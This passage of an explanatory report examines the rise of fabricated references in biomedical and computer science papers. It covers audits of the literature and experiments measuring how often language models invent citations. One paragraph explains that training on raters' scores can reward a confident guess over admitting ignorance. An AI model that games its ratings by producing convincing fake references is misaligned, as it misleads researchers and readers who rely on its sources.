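| ChatGPT search, for all logged-in users | 16 December 2024 | March to July 2025 |
| Deep research, for subscribers to the Pro plan | 2 February 2025 | May to August 2025 |

The prototype's date comes from Fortune (2024), those for ChatGPT search from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), and the last from OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). All four features came too late to have started a rise in journals in mid-2024. Only the prototype came out early enough to have started a rise on preprint servers, and few people had access to it. OpenAI said ChatGPT could now search "in a much better way than before", so it could already search to some extent, and other companies' tools may have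 mattered too. The dates fit the growth in 2025 much better.

Search, however, should reduce the number of invented references, because a tool that looks up real papers can cite those instead. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025) how dedicated academic search tools prevent invention. The model writes only a code for each source it has retrieved, and ordinary software checks the code against the database and fills in the author, title and the rest of the reference. Tay also tested 100 references from such tools and found that, compared with chatbots, they almost never invent one.

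General chatbots with search do not necessarily work this way, and what they find online may itself be false. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent works that other papers already cite. Search could also increase the number of false references even if it made each answer more reliable. If search led authors to take five times as many references from a chatbot, and the share invented fell by half, the number of invented references would still rise 2.5-fold. Nobody has measured how many references authors take from chatbots with search.

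The third quantity, the share that nobody catches, could have risen if authors came to trust the tools and stopped checking. Evidence for growing trust is thin. Research Information's *Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"* reports that researchers in Wiley's 2025 survey had lowered their expectations of AI, though people who expect less of a tool may still not check its output.

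Computer scientists took up language models early. In one estimate that Holzwarth and colleagues collected, 18% of computer science preprints had AI-assisted abstracts in February 2024, compared with 6% of papers in the *Nature* group of journals. If fabricated references depended mainly on the number of users, they should have increased in computer science well before medicine. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist, most of them in 2025 and half at the last conference alone. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 hallucinated references at one conference in 2025 and 17 at the next. The increase came this late even among early adopters, so something other than the number of users probably changed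 for everybody in 2024 and 2025. That could be new features in the models, new habits among users, or a change in publishing unrelated to AI.

### What the dates can establish about cause

The audit found a flat rate in 2023, with no sign that a rise was already under way, so the timing does not rule out language models as the cause. But it supports that explanation only weakly, partly because a rise starting at any point within about two years could also have been attributed to them. A rise in mid-2023 would have fitted ChatGPT's release plus the usual delay, and would have fitted better than the actual date. A rise in mid-2025 would have fitted the new search features.

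Comparing papers from the same period helps separate the effect of language models from other changes in publishing that could also fit the timing of the rise, because those changes affected all the papers. Across subfields of the preprint server arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found more non-existent references where more abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in AI use account statistically for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The pattern also held for individual papers. This is better evidence that language models caused the rise than the timing is, but haste could also contribute to the pattern, since an author in a hurry may be both more likely to use a chatbot and less likely to check references from any source.

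The differences between countries suggest another test. If fabricated references followed AI-assisted writing, papers from South Korea and China in 2025 should have had them about three times as often as papers from the United Kingdom. Paper mills could produce a similar difference if they sell mainly to authors in certain countries, so the test would have to compare AI-assisted papers with other papers from the same country, journals and year.

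## Studies that reach back before ChatGPT

The Lancet audit starts with papers published on 1 January 2023, according to Columbia Nursing, so it has no figures from before ChatGPT. If fabricated references were as common in 2021 as in 2025, and unusually rare in 2023, the twelvefold increase would be a return to normal. That is unlikely, but only checking older papers can rule it out.

Older papers also help researchers estimate how many references are fabricated. Any program that looks up references fails to find some real ones, because it misreads the title or the databases don't list the work. Researchers call any reference the program can't find "unmatched". Within a single year's papers, nobody can tell how many unmatched references are fabricated without checking them by hand. But programs also fail to find real references in papers from 2020 and 2021, when hardly anyone wrote with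 a language model, so the unmatched rate in those years, the baseline, shows roughly how many such failures to expect in later papers.

### Four archives since 2020

On 8 May 2026, the day after the Lancet letter appeared, Zhao and colleagues posted the largest study with a baseline from before ChatGPT. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers published since 2020. The papers came from a 10% sample of PubMed Central and from three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The Lancet audit covered almost the same number of papers, but most of them were different.

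The program extracts the title of each reference and looks for it in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, another free index of scholarly works. It doesn't need a PubMed ID or DOI, so it can catch a fabricated reference that has neither. It misses references that give a real title with the wrong authors or journal, because the title will match.

Zhao and colleagues don't treat every unmatched reference as hallucinated. They estimate how far the unmatched rate has risen above its level before language models, and they read the excess as hallucinated references. They use a regression for this, but the reasoning is simple. Let *u* be the share of references that are unmatched in a given month, *b* the baseline share, and *h* the share that are fabricated over and above what was normal before. All of the additional fabricated references go unmatched, and the rest fail at the old rate,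 so:

u = h + (1 − h)b

h = (u − b) ÷ (1 − b)

To use invented figures, if 4% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 4.3% in 2025, *h* would be 0.003 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.31%.

The calculation doesn't require anyone to judge each reference, which makes it practical for 111 million of them. Its weakness is that the estimate is a small difference between two larger numbers. If ordinary failures in the example had risen from 4% to 4.2%, about two-thirds of the estimate would be spurious. That could happen if authors cited more websites, or more papers too new for the indexes. Better indexes would reduce ordinary failures, and the calculation would then miss some fabricated references.

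The method also cannot identify who or what invented a reference. If paper mills had started to make up more references by hand in 2024, those would be counted in the excess too and labeled "hallucinated". As Badalova and Mayr note, the study treats the increase as consistent with the use of language models and draws no conclusion about the cause of any individual reference. Evidence that models are responsible has to come from which papers and authors the excess appears in.

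The estimates for August 2025 differ widely between the archives.

| Archive | Estimated share of references hallucinated | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 50 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 260 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 480 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, a figure they consider conservative. Peer review does not explain the differences between archives. Most papers in PubMed Central have been through it and most bioRxiv papers have not, yet the rate in PubMed Central is slightly higher. In all four archives, the steep growth that began in 2024 had not levelled off when the data ended in late 2025. Because the PubMed Central sample goes back to 2020 and the steep growth began only in 2024, it is unlikely that the Lancet audit started in a year with unusually few fabricated citations.

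Most of the increase comes from papers in which a small fraction of the references are unmatched, and only a little comes from papers full of them. The increase is also spread across journals. When Zhao and colleagues divided the biomedical journals into ten groups by scientific impact, the lowest group had markedly higher rates and the highest group markedly lower ones. Rates in the other eight groups ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend. Thousands of authors who each accept one or two references from a chatbot could produce this pattern, but a few corrupt journals or a few hundred papers with wholly invented bibliographies could not.

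The correlation with AI-assisted writing across arXiv subfields (*r* = 0.441) is also a check on the baseline. If the excess came only from ageing databases or careless formatting, there would be no obvious reason for it to be larger in subfields where more abstracts show signs of a language model, or in the individual papers that show the strongest signs. Fast-moving subfields could produce the first pattern, because they both adopt new tools early and cite very recent work that indexes do not yet include, but this explains differences between individual papers less well.

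Authors who cite non-existent works had published substantially less before 2023 than the authors Zhao and colleagues matched them with, but by 2025 they had nearly caught up. Papers with one author or a small team had higher rates of non-existent references than papers from large teams. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language models have made it much easier for these authors to produce papers. That is plausible, but part of the catching up may be an artifact of the comparison, because an author who publishes more papers has more chances to publish a false reference. A paper mill's customers would also go quickly from few publications to many, although the high rate among single authors fits the mills less well, because they make money by selling places on author lists.

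Submissions that arXiv's moderators reject have higher rates of non-existent references than those they accept, but most non-existent references still appear on the site. Journals remove only a fraction of them between preprint and publication. Because of this screening, the published rate is lower than the rate at which authors submit such references.

### Computer science conferences

Computer scientists have checked references in their own conference papers by hand, which biomedical researchers have not done on a similar scale. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their program looked up 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530 whose titles had no close match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for these, and each was checked at least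 twice before a verdict.

Xu and colleagues found that 1,301 of the flagged references (51%) were valid and another 490 (19%) pointed to websites, blogs and other non-academic sources. They call the remaining 739 invalid. Of these, 136 were faulty references to real papers and 603 were untraceable. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% each year from 2020 to 2024, averaging 0.89%, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

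This baseline covers almost three years of papers from before ChatGPT, and the share with an invalid reference was already well above zero. At that rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had an invalid reference, compared with the roughly 235 that did. The old rate would therefore account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025, the worst year.

Some of the older cases are ordinary mistakes that spread. Sixteen papers cite a well-known work on image recognition under the same wrong title, an error Xu and colleagues traced to the citation button on a website where authors post their papers. Others are harder to explain. A 2022 paper from the USENIX Security conference cites a work on secure computing in the 2021 proceedings of another conference, without naming an author. Xu and colleagues found no such paper in those proceedings. They suspect that some untraceable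 references are to internal or restricted documents. Authors were publishing untraceable references before they had ChatGPT, so the small number in the Lancet audit's first year can be explained without language models.

Fabricated citations rose later at these conferences than in biomedicine, with no visible increase in 2023 or 2024. Xu and colleagues suggest that early chatbots had little effect and that the change came with AI agents that can write whole sections with their references. They say they cannot establish the cause from their data alone.

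The hand checks make the positive findings reliable, but they are weak evidence of how much the program missed. Xu and colleagues examined 400 of the references it had passed and found none invalid. With a sample that size, as many as 0.75% of the passed references, or about 16,000, could still be invalid. That is more than twenty times the number of invalid references the study identified.

Sakai and colleagues found a much steeper rise at the three language-processing conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They started with 741,656 references in 17,842 papers. To limit false alarms, they concentrated on references that mention arXiv or an ACL conference, both of which keep catalogues of their own papers. Their program flagged 2,950 papers, and the team checked them all. They confirmed that 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%) cited a non-existent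 work. At the last conference the figure was 3.7%.

That study includes no papers from before ChatGPT. Sakai and colleagues left out earlier years because they expected to find almost no affected papers, since there were only 2 among the 1,561 at the first conference in 2024. Their guess is reasonable, though Xu's baseline shows that older papers can contain more untraceable references than one would expect. The narrower search probably accounts for much of the difference, because references to restricted reports or obscure old journals can be untraceable without being invented, but they are rarely cited as ACL papers.

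This affects how to read any multiple, including the Lancet team's twelvefold rise. The increase is 1.8-fold in one of these studies and ninefold in the other, largely because the number of cases counted before the rise differs. Percentage-point increases give a fairer comparison. The share of papers affected rose by about 0.7 percentage points over the baseline in Xu and colleagues' study, and by 2.3 points between 2024 and 2025 in the ACL study. In the Lancet audit, which has the largest multiple, it rose by only 0.18 points between 2023 and 2025.

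Other audits differ even on the same conference. *HALLMARK* (2026), a comparison of reference-checking programs, cites a check by the AI-detection company GPTZero of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty papers at the same conference has at least two likely hallucinated references. It reports the same proportion for USENIX Security in 2025, which would be about 22 papers. Xu and colleagues found only 11 affected papers at that conference across all six years.

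Definitions explain part of this. Russinovich and colleagues also count references that have a real title but a substantially wrong author list, which a search by title alone would accept. But they rely on their own program, RefChecker, which flagged about half of the genuine references in the small test by Badalova and Mayr. RefChecker also issues milder warnings, so that error rate may not apply to its strictest category. Still, one in twenty is best treated as an upper estimate until somebody checks those papers by hand. Like the other audits, Russinovich and colleagues found increases after ChatGPT's release, in their case at several conferences.

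### When the checking program is at fault

Automatic audits can make valid references look fabricated. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved, and he took this as a sign of widespread hallucination. He later repeated the audit and retracted that interpretation. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) explains that his first program had copied stray text along with valid DOIs, which made the lookups fail, and had extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

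For the second audit, he read the reference lists from the papers' arXiv source files instead of their PDFs, and he did not treat a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. None of the 939 references he had called phantoms in the first audit turned out to be fabricated. Of the 9,012 references he could check, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. Eleven of these were in two papers. Nine were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing, so the first audit had missed most of the fabricated references.

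İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25%. The real uncertainty must be larger, because fabricated references come in clusters and nearly all of those in the sample came from two papers. If the sample had included two other papers in their place, the estimate could easily have been half or twice as large.

*Testing Our Foundations*, the study of computing education, goes back to 2021 and also found that most suspicious references were false alarms. It checked 113,588 references from 5,225 papers and flagged 464, either because the listed authors did not match the title or because a title search found nothing. After repeated manual searches, 30 remained suspect. A common source of false alarms was the publisher's database, which had dropped or changed authors' names that were correct in the printed paper.

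All 30 false references came from papers published in 2025 and 2026, with 13 from 2025 and 17 from the first months of 2026. The candidates from 2021 to 2024 included none. This is the cleanest baseline available for judging cause, but it comes from a small field and a deliberately strict definition. A reference had to contain verifiably false information, so an older one that merely could not be traced would not have counted. Only 13 of the 30 are fabricated references in the sense of the Lancet audit, because the other 17 combine a real title with false authors.

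Conference organisers have had the same difficulty. According to *HALLMARK*, the machine-learning conference ICLR used an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false positives.

False alarms distort Zhao and colleagues' estimate less than İlter's first one, because he had no baseline to subtract. If his program had also failed on 17% of the references in papers from 2021, the comparison would have shown no increase. Ordinary failures could still have become more common over time, and the ACL study allows a rough test of that. The share of papers with a flagged reference rose by 3.8 percentage points, from 14.3% in 2024 to 18.1% in 2025, while the share with a confirmed non-existent work rose by 2.3 points. The rise in flags therefore overstated the confirmed rise by about 60%. The hand checkers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so the true error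 is probably smaller. An error of that size would affect the estimated total but could not produce an apparent rise where there was none.

### Why the figures for PubMed Central differ twentyfold

The published figures are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Study | Literature | What it counts | Earlier rate | Rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit | PubMed Central | Papers with a fabricated reference | 0.035% (2023) | 0.22% |
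| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central | References unmatched beyond the baseline | Baseline subtracted | 0.27% (August) |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | Papers with an invalid reference | 0.89% (2020 to 2024) | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL conferences | Papers citing a non-existent work | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% |

The first figure for PubMed Central is a share of papers and the second a share of references, so although they look almost the same, the first has to be converted to a share of references before they can be compared. CIDRAP gives the Lancet audit's rate at the end of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The audit checked about 39 references per paper, so this is 51.3 out of about 393,000 references, or 0.013%. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is about 21 times as high. It implies one fabricated reference for every seven papers, whereas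 the audit found one for every 195.

The audit only counted references that had a usable identifier, which could explain the whole gap by itself. A typical paper has 51 references, so at a rate of 0.27%, 10,000 papers would contain about 1,370 fabricated references. The audit found 51 and dropped about 115,000 references from the same number of papers because they lacked a usable identifier. If the other 1,320 or so fabricated references were all among those dropped, about 1.1% of the dropped references would be fabricated. That rate is high but believable, since an invented paper has no identifier of its own.

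Overcounting by Zhao and colleagues probably explains some of the gap. Their figure includes every kind of unmatched reference that has become more common, while the Lancet team tried to confirm that each reference on its list was fabricated. The only hand-checked figure for arXiv papers is İlter's 0.14%, a little over a third of Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.39%. His 50 papers are a poor sample of arXiv, so the comparison is crude. But even if the PubMed Central estimate were too high by the same factor, the rate would be about 0.1%, still seven times the audit's.

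The Lancet team's search could also have missed some fabricated references. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and some of these works do not exist. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for a paper supposedly presented at ACL 2024 that was never published, though other authors cite it. If the audit's title search accepted such an entry as a match, it would have recorded a fabricated reference as a real paper with the wrong number. These entries have multiplied since 2024, so the audit may have missed a growing share. They also make the cause harder to establish, because an author can copy a non-existent work from Google Scholar without ever using a chatbot. A language model may have originally invented the reference, but the paper that cites it would be evidence of careless copying.

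The difference in dates has a small effect in the other direction. The Lancet figure covers October to December, and the other covers August. Because the rate was rising, figures for the same month would be slightly further apart.

The studies disagree far more about the number of fabricated references than about when the increase began. Zhao and colleagues ignore identifiers, and they find the steepest growth starting at the same time in the same archive. Changes in how publishers' software attaches identifiers to references therefore cannot have produced the rise, although they may have affected its size in the Lancet audit. The twelvefold figure applies only to the references that the audit could examine.

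*Nature* published another estimate in April 2026, that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 "might include invalid references generated by AI", according to Retraction Watch. This is hard to reconcile with the Lancet audit's rate of one paper in 458. At that rate, even 20,000 affected publications would require more than nine million publications in total, which exceeds the usual estimates of journal articles published in a year. But *Nature* did not limit its estimate to biomedicine, and "invalid" references can include more than citations of works that do not exist.

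It agrees much better with the 146,932 references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for the same year. If affected papers averaged 1.6 such references, as in the Lancet audit in early 2026, about 92,000 papers would contain them. If the average were three, about 49,000 would.

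## Experiments on what language models do when asked for references

Since early 2023, researchers have tested language models by asking them for references and looking up each one. Any false reference in these tests came from the model, whereas one found in an audit of published papers may have another source.

### How a model comes to invent a reference

A model can combine parts of real references into a citation for a work that does not exist. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, when asked for sources on a marketing method, cited a 2010 paper called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The model took some of the authors' surnames from one real paper, the opening of the title from a second and the journal from a third, and made up the rest.

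Niimi tested how much recall of a reference depends on how often it appeared in the training text, using citation counts as a stand-in for that frequency. He asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty topics in computer science and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Each reference to a real paper received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the true record. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count (*r* = 0.75), by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations.

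Niimi puts the start of reliable recall at around 90 citations and finds nearly word-for-word recall from 1,248. Both thresholds are rough. The second is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the group that the model reproduced almost perfectly, and the model still gave one paper with 19,612 citations a wrong title that sounds like a survey's. Invented papers have no citations, so the curve covers only real ones and measures how accurately the model reproduces a reference, not how often it invents one.

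Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews in June 2025 and checked the 176 references. GPT-4o had invented 20% of them. The share was 6% for major depression, which has an enormous literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. In the review that covered only digital treatments for binge eating disorder, it was 46% (11 of 24).

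Recent papers cause the same difficulty, because few or none of them were in the training text. In the benchmark that Xu and colleagues ran alongside their audit of computer science conferences, the share of false references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. A chatbot is therefore especially likely to give false references when an author asks for the latest work on a narrow medical question.

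Training can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. After the model has learned from text, developers adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Niimi, citing earlier research, notes that this can penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident, well-formed reply. Suppose raters give one point for a correct reference and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 points on average, so guessing scores higher than saying "I don't know". If the raters do not look the reference up, a convincing fake may also get the full point.

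The models' answers still give some indication of which references are false. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models gave inconsistent author names for papers they had invented but recalled real papers' authors accurately. A writer who asks only once and gets a confident answer does not see this inconsistency.

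### Tests of ChatGPT in 2023

The first experiments came within months of ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short papers on 42 general topics (*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, 2023). The free version, GPT-3.5, fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and the paid version, GPT-4, fabricated 18% of its 414.

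In the same month, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 30 short medical papers whose references had to include a PubMed ID (*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, 2023). Of the 115 references, 47% were fabricated, 46% described a real paper inaccurately, and only 7% were correct. More than 90% had the wrong PubMed ID.

CIDRAP quotes a range of 30 to 69% from the Lancet letter, which comes from studies of this kind. The top of the range matches the result of a medical study of 59 references, one of six earlier tests that Walters and Wilder list. But another medical study on their list found only 17%, and GPT-4's 18% is also below the range. The models behind the range were already a year old when the rate of fabricated citations in biomedical papers began to climb in mid-2024.

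### The Lancet team's test of 26 models

Topaz and colleagues tested a much wider set of models in 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference, including its title, authors, journal, year and PubMed ID or DOI. In 50 passages, the team had already identified the removed reference as fabricated. In the other 19, which served as controls, the removed reference was real. The models, released by eight developers between March 2023 and May 2026, could not search the web. The team repeated the requests with two wordings and, where possible, two settings for randomness, and collected 24,518 usable answers.

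The models invented a paper in 55.4% of the answers. They named a real paper with a working identifier in 30.9% and a real paper with a wrong or missing identifier in 12.0%. They declined to answer in 1.7%. The table shows ten of the 26 models. Each row adds up to less than 100% because the table leaves out real papers without a working identifier.

| Model | Released | Invented paper | Real paper with working identifier | Declined |
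|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2% | 24.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 47.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 83.4% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 50.6% | 34.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13.0% | 76.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 36.4% | 52.3% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 3B | December 2025 | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18.5% | 77.6% | 0.3% |
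| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% | 75.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2% | 34.8% | 52.1% |

The models' results ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, so the average depends heavily on which models the team chose. Several were small models that probably few researchers use to write papers, and small models did badly. Among models from the same developer, the smallest always named the fewest real papers with working identifiers. Models with published weights did not do clearly better or worse than the others.

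The five models released in 2026 invented a paper in 35.3% of their answers. Mistral Small produced about half of those inventions, and the other four models together had a rate of about 24%. The Lancet audit ended on 18 February 2026, before papers written with these five models could have passed through most journals, so they are nearly irrelevant to it. The 21 older models had a rate of about 59%, calculated from the team's figures. Models released after May 2026, when the newest one in the test came out, may do better, but they also came out after the rise.

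Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, mainly because it refused about half of the requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details. When it did answer, it invented a paper 21.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never refused. Its refusals also meant that it named a real paper with a working identifier less than half as often as Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 14.9% of requests. The other 24 models nearly always produced a reference, real or invented.

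Even when the model cited a real paper with a working identifier, it often gave false authors. It got the journal right in 97.1% of these references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the others. Niimi found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1. Its accuracy on titles and first authors rose at fairly low citation counts, but it got co-authors mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. He suggests that titles and first authors appear in many kinds of text, while full author lists rarely appear outside bibliographies.

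Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 found real papers about equally often, but Sonnet named the correct authors for 28.7% of those papers and Opus for 78.7%. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its answers. The Lancet audit would not count the references with wrong authors as fabricated, because their titles match real papers.

### Why the answers did not match the printed fakes

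Language models given the 50 passages that had carried fabricated references rarely produced anything similar to the printed fakes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the titles in their answers had an average similarity of 0.34 to the printed ones, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. One might expect closer matches if language models had written the fakes.

This makes it unlikely that the models had learned these particular fakes from published papers and were repeating them. It does not show that people wrote the originals, because hallucinated references vary from one attempt to the next. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put each request to the same model three times. References that came up only once matched a real paper 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those that came up at least twice. Xu and colleagues also found that models repeat real references much more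 consistently than false ones. Nobody knows which models, if any, were used for the 50 papers, or with what prompts. A reference that ChatGPT invented for one of those papers in 2024 is unlikely to reappear when a different model gets a different prompt in 2026.

The score of 0.34 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. It measures shared runs of characters, so two unrelated titles about the same disease will score above zero. The average also seems to include answers that named real papers, which would lower it. A better test would compare several titles invented by the same model for the same passage, to see whether the printed fakes are as similar to the models' inventions as those inventions are to each other. But a title made up by a person would probably score low as well, so the result isn't evidence for or against language models as the source. Topaz and colleagues similarly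 conclude that the low overlap is consistent with models inventing new titles each time but does not establish a shared mechanism.

### How much the rate depends on the request

Another medical test from 2026 used ordinary chatbots rather than the programming interfaces used by Topaz and colleagues. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. They switched web search off and told the models not to make anything up. The models still invented 85 of the 300 references (28.3%). DeepSeek-V3 invented 8%, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. With only ten references per topic, the results varied widely. Grok-4 made no mistakes on raised pressure in the skull but invented nine of its ten references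 on the after-effects of a type of brain haemorrhage.

Of the 85 invented papers, 54% had no identifier, so the Lancet audit usually could not have detected them. Others would fit the audit's pattern exactly, because 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented papers in the psychiatry test led to real but unrelated articles.

Naser's test was far larger, with 69,557 references from ten models in four fields. The share he classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and was 39.4% in biomedicine. These figures are probably much too high. He scored each reference out of 100 for its match with a database record and called everything below 80 hallucinated. More than half of the rejected references scored between 65 and 79, and when he had another language model search the web for 75 of these, it found 71 to be real. Counting all references that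 scored 65 to 79 as real lowers the overall share from 42% to 17%, and puts individual models between 9% and 24%.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. Half of the 331,809 references were false, and the rate ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The definition is not a serious problem here, because the team checked 400 "false" references by hand and only 8 turned out to be something else.

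Two of the models also appear in the tests by Naser and by Topaz and colleagues.

| Test | Request | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | List 10 to 30 references in an area of computer science | 14% | 46% |
| Naser, strict definition | List or choose papers on a topic in one of four fields | 29% | 34% |
| Naser, near matches counted as real | The same | 14% | 12% |
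| Topaz and colleagues | Supply the reference missing from a biomedical passage | 44% | 48% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was about three times as likely to invent a reference for a biomedical passage as for a list. Both the subject and the type of request may explain this difference. A model that is free to cite any paper can name famous ones it has memorized, while a model that has to support a particular sentence may need an obscure paper. The difference does not appear in every model, since Llama 4 Maverick did almost equally badly in the tests by Xu and by Topaz. The passages are probably the more realistic test for deciding what caused the rise in fabricated citations, since Topaz told CBS News that false references arise when an author states a fact and asks AI for a citation.

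Naser also tried to test whether models cite papers when nobody asks them to. His instructions told the models not to cite specific papers or authors, and he found no formal references in 3,030 answers. He concludes that asking for references causes the hallucination, but the result shows only that the models followed his instructions. It doesn't show what they do when a prompt leaves references unmentioned. Topaz got a false reference while only polishing a commentary, which suggests that models sometimes add references unasked, though nobody has measured how often.

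### What live search changes

Most of these tests relied on the models' memory alone, whereas an author in 2025 could let ChatGPT search the web. A direct test of the effect of search would give the same model the same requests with search on and off. Xu and colleagues came close, and reported that search had no consistent effect across their models. But they seem to have turned it on together with an instruction to reason step by step, so we can't separate the effects of the two.

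Their published rates do set a minimum for how often some models gave false references with search enabled. Half of the requests had search enabled, and Grok 4 Fast returned false references 80% of the time overall. Even if every reference it gave without search was false, 60% of those it gave with search enabled must have been false too. By the same reasoning, the minimum for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 19%. Models may give false references with search enabled partly because enabling it does not guarantee that they use it for each reference.

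Some other products invent far fewer references. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians put two medical requests to six chat tools. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, invented no references. Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, invented 10 of 334 (3%). ChatGPT invented 125 of 177 (71%), Gemini 63%, Microsoft's Copilot 42% and Claude 27%. The librarians ran the test in August and September 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the same products today, but they date from the period when the fabrication rate was beginning to climb. The test compared whole products, so web search may not be the only reason for the differences.

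*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested newer models on a narrower task. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were given the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference, with search on. The models invented only 1.8% of the details but left out 10.1%, and only 50.9% of the references were completely correct. Results were worst in medicine, one of four disciplines tested. Because the models were given real titles, the 1.8% cannot be compared with the rates of invented papers in the other tests.

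The test does show that models with search still rely on memory. They searched for 97% of the papers, yet got 92.7% of the details right for famous papers and only 65.0% for new ones. If they had copied what they found, they should have been nearly as accurate on new papers as on famous ones. Rao and Callison-Burch also had ordinary software fetch the publisher's record, then asked the model to correct its reference to match that record. The share of completely correct references rose to 78.3%.

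### Whether models invent enough references to explain the rise

The experiments leave little doubt that models can produce false references at high rates. To see whether the rates are high enough to explain the rise, we can divide the number of additional fabricated references by the fraction of models' references that are false. The result is the number of references that authors would have to take from models and publish without checking.

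The Lancet audit found about 47 more fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 than in 2023. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 comes to about 1,370 per 10,000. Without search, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 invented 36% of the references they gave, while Perplexity invented 3% in 2024.

| Share that the model invents | Unchecked references needed per 100 papers, Lancet audit | Unchecked references needed per 100 papers, Zhao and colleagues |
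|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.3 | 38 |
| 3% | 16 | 457 |

A hundred papers contain about 5,100 references. At the higher rate, authors would need to take less than 1% of their references from a model to account for even the larger estimate, which is easy to believe because most papers by then involved AI-assisted writing. At the lower rate, they would need to take about 9%, or between four and five references per paper, which is much harder to believe. So the larger estimate is difficult to explain if most authors used tools as reliable as Perplexity, but not if many used a chatbot without search.

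OpenAI's main models did not become more likely to invent references while the fabrication rate was climbing, so such a change does not explain why the rate rose when it did. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the share of invented references was 36% for GPT-4o, 38% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for GPT-5.2, which were released between May 2024 and December 2025. All three did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 61%.

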